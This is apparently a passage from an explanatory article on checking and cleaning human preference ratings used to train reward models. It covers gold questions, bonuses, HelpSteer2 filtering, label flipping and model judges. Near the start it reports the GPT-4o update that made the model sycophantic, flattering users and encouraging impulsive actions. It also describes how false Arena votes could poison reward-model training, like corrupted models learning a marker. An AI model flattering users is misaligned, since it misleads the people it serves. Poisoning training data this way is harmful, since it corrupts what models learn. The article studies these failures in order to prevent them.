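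False votes could also reach training data. LMArena (2025), which runs the site, says it publishes a fraction of its data, including prompts, votes and the models compared. Wen and colleagues, for instance, used Chatbot Arena votes to train a reward model. An attack with 20,000 votes would make up only about 1% of the 1.7 million votes, probably too little to change what a reward model learns about most answers. But if the false votes consistently favour a model with a recognisable style, the reward model could learn to favour that style, much as the corrupted reward models learned to respond to a marker.

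### Flattery without an attacker

Sincere positive feedback from users contributed to a larger failure than any attack described here. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. The company changed the model's system prompt on the night of 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

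The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. Suppose, for example, that the main signal scores an honest answer 1 point above a flattering one, while the vote signal scores the flattering answer 2 points higher. If the main signal has a weight of 80% and the vote signal 20%, the honest answer leads by 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4 points. If the weights change to 60% and 40%, the flattering answer leads by 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 points, even though both signals still give the answers the same scores.

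Removing spammers and trolls would not have solved GPT-4o's sycophancy problem, because many of the users who approved of flattering answers were presumably sincere, though some might have changed their minds later. OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

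It is unclear how much of the change came from the votes. In what it calls an early assessment, OpenAI says that several changes that had each looked beneficial alone may have contributed. It gives no results for a version trained without the votes. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, considers any use of thumbs-up data risky because the ways it can go wrong are poorly understood.

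The tests before release had a weakness similar to that of the training signal. OpenAI gave the new version to a small number of users and measured their votes, preferences and usage, so a model that had learned to please users was likely to do well. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update because users seemed to like it. It has since promised to let such concerns block a launch, even when the user tests look good.

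## Tests of screening, filtering and weighting

Sincere votes for flattery are hard to screen out, but other bad ratings are easier to stop. A client can act at any point from recruiting workers to training the scorer, but each check has gaps:

| Check | Bad ratings it catches | Bad ratings it misses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qualification test | Errors by people who lack the skill or misread the task | Carelessness that starts after the test |
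| Training and clear instructions | Honest errors, and disagreement that a rule can settle | Spam and malicious ratings |
| Gold questions | Random clicking | Pasted machine answers, and lies on other topics |
| Repeated items | Random clicking | Any error the worker makes twice |
| Bonuses for accuracy | Carelessness in workers who could do better | Errors that workers can't see |
| Review of suspicious work | Copied text and implausible speed | A bad rating that took a normal amount of time |
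| Removing raters | Spam and reversed scales | Rare lies by people with good records |
| Removing items | Isolated wrong labels and pairs with a vague prompt | Errors that the filter shares |
| Weighting | Noise from partly reliable raters | Errors that most raters share |

### Tests and instructions before the work

A qualification test measures applicants' ability once, by having them rate sample answers before they get paid tasks. In interviews, CloudResearch found accounts that several people shared or rented out, so the person who passes may not be the one who later does the rating. Xu and Malkin's survey showed that a good record with other clients offers little protection either.

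A client can also choose tasks to suit the workers. *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) describes how NVIDIA collected ratings for about 10,000 pairs of answers through the vendor Scale AI. The raters were fluent in English but had no programming expertise, so the researchers left out prompts in other languages and tried to filter out prompts that contained code. This avoids errors that extra votes might not correct, but a scorer trained on the data sees few examples of code or languages other than English.

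Instructions reduce both errors and disagreement, because they replace the rater's own standard with the client's. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) prints the guidelines for a second part of the same tasks, in which raters compared the two answers after grading each one. Raters had to give priority to following the prompt, then to correctness, formatting and clarity. They had to search the internet when unsure of a fact, and to prefer the shorter answer if two were otherwise tied. Under these rules, the Moon answer with the false sentence about the far side should lose, no matter how much a rater values its causal account. But guidelines don't improve the work of a rater who skips them or clicks without reading the answers.

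### Gold questions

Suppose a client mixes in ten yes-or-no gold questions and sets a pass mark of eight. There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 equally likely patterns of random clicks, and 45 + 10 + 1 = 56 of them contain eight, nine or ten right answers. A random clicker therefore passes 5.5% of the time. A worker who is right 90% of the time passes with probability

45 × 0.9⁸ × 0.1² + 10 × 0.9⁹ × 0.1 + 0.9¹⁰ = 0.93

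The 7% of careful workers who fail can outnumber the spammers. If 50 of 1,000 workers click at random, about 47 of them fail the test, but so do about 67 of the 950 careful workers. If the client dismisses everyone who fails, more than half of those dismissed are careful workers. Repeating the test makes this worse, because 35% of careful workers would fail at least one of six tests.

Adding questions reduces both kinds of error. With 20 questions and a pass mark of 15, 2.1% of random clickers pass and 1.1% of careful workers fail, so the client would wrongly dismiss about 11 people instead of 67. However, each worker has to do ten more tasks that produce no new labels.

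Some bad raters pass easily. A worker who recognises the gold questions, perhaps from a list that other workers share, can answer those correctly and click through the rest. A worker who pastes answers from a language model with 95% accuracy passes 98.8% of the time, more often than the careful worker. Partial effort is also hard to catch. Someone who reads half the questions and guesses the rest is right about 70% of the time and passes 38% of the time.

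*Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) derives two criteria for golden questions in preference data. The right answer should be nearly certain, and the question should look like an ordinary task so that it is harder to recognise. Certainty matters because careful raters often disagree about close pairs. If 95% of careful raters would choose the same answer, 11 questions are enough to pass at least 95% of careful workers and fail at least 95% of random clickers. If only 60% would, the same reliability takes about 270 questions.

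Liu and colleagues used a reward model to pick suitable gold questions, which have a "known" answer, and tested them on Prolific. The questions revealed workers' behaviour better than instructed manipulation checks, a standard survey technique in which the text tells participants which option to select. However, a reward model can be wrong even when its confidence is high. If it overrates long answers, some gold questions may have the wrong "known" answer, and the test will penalise the workers who read most carefully.

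Repeated items avoid this problem because they need no known answers, though they still miss any error that a worker makes twice.

### Bonuses for accuracy

Gold questions can be used to set workers' pay as well as to dismiss them. Earlier research found that higher pay increased the amount of crowd work but not its quality, perhaps because careless workers received it too. Liu and colleagues analyse a contract with a base wage and a bonus for passing a test. With the ten-question test and a $10 bonus, careful work earns $8.75 more on average than random clicking, because it raises the chance of passing from 5.5% to 93%. Moving from half attention to full attention raises average pay by $5.47, so a worker who values the extra effort at less than that is better off reading every question.

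Because the company can't observe effort, this arrangement costs more than an ideal one that pays for effort directly. Liu and colleagues assume that workers dislike risk, so the company must compensate careful workers for the chance of failing by bad luck. In an ordinary statistical test, the chance of a mistake falls exponentially as the number of questions n grows. Here workers adjust their effort to the test, and the extra cost shrinks only at a rate of about 1/√(n log n), which falls by about 60% when n rises from 10 to 40.

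A bonus helps only workers who can find the right answer. Wen and colleagues paid readers extra for correct judgements, but the readers still approved most of the trained model's wrong answers about stories. Liu and colleagues' experiments measured how workers behaved, so they don't show how much the better labels would improve a scorer.

### The checks behind HelpSteer2

Few developers describe their checks in as much detail as NVIDIA. For its HelpSteer2 dataset, at least three raters from a pool of about 1,000 graded each answer from 0 to 4 for helpfulness and four other qualities. When their helpfulness grades differed by more than two points, two more people rated the answer. Staff at the vendor, Scale AI, reviewed every annotation at least twice, and the company removed work by raters whom it considered untrustworthy or who consistently disagreed with others. Together, Scale AI and the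 researchers discarded about half of all annotations.

Agreement on helpfulness, measured by a version of Cohen's kappa that penalises large differences more heavily, rose from 0.47 to 0.71 during collection and to 0.79 after a final filter. It rose during collection partly because the researchers clarified how to grade unclear cases, such as answers to confusing prompts. This may have improved the ratings. They also kept only the three closest ratings for each answer, which raises agreement whether or not the ratings are good.

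The preference labels from the same tasks went through similar steps:

1. Three to five raters compared each pair on a scale from −3 (the first answer is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), with no option for a tie, and explained their choice in writing. They could also mark both answers as invalid.
2. The researchers kept the three closest ratings and rounded their average to a whole number.
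3. They dropped the 10% of tasks in which those three ratings still spanned more than two points.
4. They dropped the pairs whose rounded average was 0, which made up 22% of the samples.

The filtering left 7,118 pairs. Agreement (kappa) rose from 0.49 for the raw ratings to 0.84 after the third step and 0.88 after the fourth. Wang and colleagues take the final figure as a sign of good reliability, but the selection alone would have raised it. If three people answer yes-or-no questions at random and the client keeps only the unanimous items, a quarter of the items remain and agreement on them is perfect, even though the labels carry no information.

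The procedure can also hide real disagreement. Suppose five raters give −3, −2, 1, 2 and 3. The procedure keeps the three closest ratings, 1, 2 and 3, so it records a clear win for the second answer and discards the ratings of the two people who firmly preferred the first. Ratings of −1, −1 and 1 average to 0 after rounding, so a two-to-one vote for the first answer counts as no preference. The procedure treats nearly all such splits as noise, although whether they are noise or information is disputed, as described earlier.

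The resulting scorers did well on RewardBench. Wang and colleagues trained the same 70-billion-parameter model on four datasets. It scored 88.8% with HelpSteer2, 79.1% with Open Assistant (a volunteer-made dataset), 73.9% with HH-RLHF (about 15 times larger than HelpSteer2) and 66.1% with HelpSteer2's predecessor. The careful selection caused no visible loss on hard comparisons either. In the category that pairs a good answer with a great one, the HelpSteer2 scorer reached 80.3%, and the other three scored below 60%. But each test pair has an official right answer, so RewardBench can't measure what a scorer lost on contested questions.

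The predecessor, *HelpSteer* (2023), is the most useful comparison because its annotations also went through automated checks and at least two human reviews. Those reviews evidently weren't enough to produce a good scorer. The biggest change in quality control was having at least three raters per answer instead of one. NVIDIA also switched to more realistic prompts and to answers from stronger and more varied models, so the 22.7-point gain can't all be due to better quality control.

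### Removing or flipping suspicious labels

Developers can use trained reward models to look for bad labels in a finished dataset. In *Reward Modeling Requires Automatic Adjustment Based on Data Quality*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) trained ten reward models on the same HH-RLHF pairs in different orders. They defined a pair's preference strength as the average amount by which the ten models scored the chosen answer above the rejected one. This value was negative for about 25% of the pairs, meaning that the models on average scored the rejected answer higher.

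To check the measure, the researchers had GPT-4 relabel the validation pairs and sorted them into groups of 500 by strength. GPT-4 agreed with the original label on 16% of pairs in the group with the lowest strength, 54% in the group nearest zero and 96% in the group with the highest. The researchers then trained a separate reward model on each tenth of the training data, ranked by strength. Models trained on the lowest two tenths did worse than chance, and those trained on the next two did about as well as chance. The model trained on the top tenth was not the best, because it overfitted to such easy pairs.

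Flipping the labels in the lowest tenths made them about as useful as ordinary data. As a rough rule, when a fraction e of labels is wrong, it takes 1 / (1 − 2e)² of them to match one correct label. If 84% of the labels in a group are wrong, flipping leaves 16% wrong, and each flipped label is worth about 0.45 of a correct one. If 60% are wrong, flipping leaves 40% wrong, and each is worth only 0.04. Deleting the group then loses almost nothing and avoids making the 40% that were right wrong.

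A related filter, described by Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025) in *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, drops pairs on which raters would be almost evenly split. Most datasets have only one label per pair. If 60% of raters would prefer answer A, the ideal loss gives the two possible labels weights of 0.6 and 0.4, but a single label gives one a weight of 1 and the other 0. The mismatch is smaller when nearly all raters agree. Estimating the split directly would be expensive, since measuring it to within ten percentage points can take 97 labels for one pair.

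Lin and colleagues therefore trained an initial reward model on HH-RLHF, kept the pairs with the largest score differences and trained again on those pairs. The table shows how often GPT-4 preferred the final policy's answers to the chosen answers in the test data. The figures in brackets are the share of pairs kept. For both kinds of removal, the table gives the best result among the several shares tested.

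| Policy | All pairs | Random pairs removed | Close pairs removed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenLLaMA-3B | 64.8% | 61.5% (70%) | 69.9% (40%) |
| Llama-2-7B | 80.1% | 80.5% (40%) | 89.8% (60%) |
| Mistral-7B | 64.3% | 68.8% (60%) | 75.0% (50%) |
| Llama-2-7B with DPO | 66.8% | 62.2% (90%) | 73.6% (60%) |

Removing close pairs beat random removal by 6 to 11 points. Choosing the best of several shares somewhat overstates the gains, and with 512 test prompts, a difference of four or five points could be due to chance. Mistral-7B improved after random removal, so a smaller dataset can give a better result even when nobody has checked the labels.

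The filter left the reward model's accuracy on test pairs about the same but raised its confidence, which Lin and colleagues describe as higher "calibrated accuracy". Higher confidence without higher accuracy isn't obviously an improvement. When the filter kept less than 50% to 60% of the pairs, win rates generally fell, and the researchers suspect that the remaining pairs taught the reward model an oversimplified preference. The filter also removes hard pairs rather than mislabeled ones, because it ignores the sign of the score difference and so keeps a pair even if the initial model is confident that the label is wrong.

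### Thirteen cleaning methods compared

In *Clean First, Align Later*, Yeh and Li (2025) tested 13 cleaning methods on four datasets. They trained Llama3-8B with DPO on each cleaned version and scored its answers with a reward model not used in the cleaning. The table shows the average scores for some of the methods. Scores are comparable only within a column.

| Cleaning method | HH-RLHF | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
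| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 6.00 | 4.11 | 6.32 | 6.51 |
| Remove if most of six reward models reject the label | 7.29 | 4.25 | 8.48 | 6.83 |
| Flip if most of six reward models reject the label | 7.01 | 4.03 | 3.18 | 5.46 |
| Remove if all six reject the label | 6.28 | 4.05 | 3.27 | 5.21 |
| Remove if GPT-4o rejects the label | 6.11 | 4.19 | 6.93 | 5.66 |
| Flip if GPT-4o rejects the label | 5.77 | 3.99 | 5.75 | 5.30 |
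| Remove pairs with the lowest preference strength | 6.33 | 3.89 | 6.48 | 6.53 |
| Keep the 6,000 most complex prompts | 6.72 | 4.00 | 7.03 | 6.52 |

Removing pairs by majority vote gave the best score on every dataset. Among all methods tested with both removal and flipping, removal did better in 16 of 20 comparisons. Yeh and Li read 50 of the HelpSteer2 pairs that the majority had rejected and found that many had poor prompts, such as a bare greeting or a request for product descriptions without any product data. Both answers to such a prompt tend to be generic or invented, so neither label is very useful.

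Individual results in this table may be unreliable. On PKU-SafeRLHF, removing the pairs that all six models reject cut the score by nearly half, while removing the larger group that most of them reject, which includes those same pairs, raised it by a third. Better labels are unlikely to explain both results, so training runs may vary a great deal. The paper's other measure, the "win-tie rate", is the share of answers that win or tie against those of the model trained on uncleaned data. It is easy to misread because two equally good models that tie on 30% of prompts would each score 65%.

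The evidence that majority removal works is stronger. It also raised the score in 26 of 28 further combinations of dataset and training algorithm. With four other base models, it helped every time on HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF but in only three of eight cases on UltraFeedback and HelpSteer2. NVIDIA had already applied its own checks to HelpSteer2, so another filter may have had little to add.

Why it works is less clear. Yeh and Li suggest that when both answers are harmful, GPT-4o has to pick one and so keeps about half of these pairs, whereas six models split their votes and remove more. But if six models vote at random, four or more reject the label only 34% of the time, so a majority rule would keep more of these pairs than GPT-4o does. Selecting complex prompts (the last row of the table) involves no check of the labels, yet it still beat the uncleaned data on HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF.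 Part of the benefit of cleaning may therefore come from better prompts rather than fewer wrong labels.

How much data to remove depends on the dataset. Yeh and Li recommend removing 20% to 30%, but their results vary too much to support a general rule. When they removed the pairs with the lowest preference strength from UltraFeedback, the score fell at every share they tried, to 3.99 with 10% removed and 3.73 with 40% removed.

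### Weighting instead of removing

Weighting lets a developer keep doubtful labels but reduce their influence. The Dawid-Skene model weights labels by rater, and the same idea can be applied to pairs. In their preference-strength experiments, Wang and colleagues also replaced each label with a soft one, the logistic function of the pair's strength. A strength of 3 becomes a target of 95% for the recorded choice, 0 becomes 50%, and −2 becomes 12%, which reverses the label without treating the reversal as certain. The table shows wins and losses against ordinary training in 100 comparisons each, judged by a version of GPT-4; the rest were ties.

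| Treatment | Harmlessness | Helpfulness | Reddit summaries | News summaries |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flipping the weakest labels | 66–10 | 20–20 | 53–42 | 53–35 |
| Soft labels | 69–7 | 24–16 | 64–28 | 61–34 |

Soft labels did at least slightly better on all four tasks, but the gain in helpfulness is small enough to be chance.

Raters can also supply the weights. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang and colleagues multiplied each pair's loss by its rated strength, so that "much better" counted three times as much as "slightly better". Accuracy rose from 91.5% to 92.7% on RewardBench, and from 80.3% to 83.5% on comparisons between good and great answers, without discarding any more pairs. They tuned the learning rate separately for each version, and a gain this size may not hold on other tests. It is still a cheap improvement for a client who already asks raters how strongly they prefer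 an answer.

### When a model cleans its own training data

Preference strength, like Cleanlab's estimates, comes from models trained on the labels being checked, so a bias that most raters share can make it flag correct labels. If workers favour the longer answer on 60% of the pairs in which the shorter one is better, the correct labels on the other 40% get a negative strength. Once the developer removes or flips those labels, every remaining label on these pairs is wrong, yet the data looks more consistent.

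Outside models, such as those in Yeh and Li's committee, reduce this risk but don't remove it. Public reward models may have learned from some of the same datasets, and the model that scored the results may share their preferences. Yeh and Li acknowledge that without verified labels they can't measure how many good pairs a filter discards or how many bad ones it misses. A few hundred pairs with carefully checked labels would make this possible, and would also show whether the discarded pairs were wrong, difficult or merely unpopular.

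*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes a way to apply human judgement on a much larger scale. People supply carefully checked labels, and language models use them as guidance to judge the rest. An error in the human guidance could therefore spread to millions of labels. The collection has 40 million preference pairs, 26 million of them curated. Checking the curated pairs by hand would take more than 430,000 hours at one minute per pair. The eight resulting reward models have between 0.6 and 8 billion parameters. The largest ranked first among open reward models on all seven benchmarks in the paper, including tests of factual correctness and resistance to style biases, and the 1.7-billion-parameter version beat the best earlier 70-billion-parameter model on average. These rankings don't isolate the effect of the curation, since the competing models also differed in the amount of data and the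 base model.

### Language models in place of crowdworkers

If models can check most labels, they might also replace raters. Gilardi, Alizadeh and Kubli (2023) found that ChatGPT's labels matched those of trained research assistants more often than Mechanical Turk workers' labels did, at a small fraction of the price. The tasks mostly involved sorting tweets and news articles by topic, stance or framing, which is different from judging which of two long answers is more accurate and helpful.

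Later tests on that job gave mixed results. In support of replacement, Wang and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with human judgements of model answers 91% of the time, almost as often as people agreed with each other (93%). Machine labels can also train a good scorer. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on data generated by GPT-4 scored 90.8% on the RewardBench leaderboard of June 2024, slightly more than the 70-billion-parameter model trained on HelpSteer2.

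The strongest evidence that human ratings add something comes from *HelpSteer2-Preference*. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct scored 84.0% on RewardBench when it judged the answers without further training, and GPT-4o scored 86.7%. After training on the human ratings and preferences, the Llama model scored 94.1%, and its score on comparisons between good and great answers rose from 70.2% to 85.7%. Some of this gain may come from practice at the task, which machine labels could also have provided. But when Yeh and Li used GPT-4o to remove labels from HelpSteer2, the resulting policy's score fell from 6.51 to 5.66, so at least in that test GPT-4o's filtering did not improve on carefully checked human labels.

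These judges all date from 2023 and 2024, and today's much stronger models are probably more accurate on checkable questions. Greater accuracy doesn't make their errors independent, though. A client who replaces five workers with five calls to the same model may get the same mistake five times, and in the panel study described earlier, even nine different models gave only about as much information as two independent judges. Models also can't settle what users want when careful people disagree. Labels from proprietary models are legally risky for a company that trains its own models because, according to Wang and colleagues, providers forbid customers to use the outputs to develop competing models.
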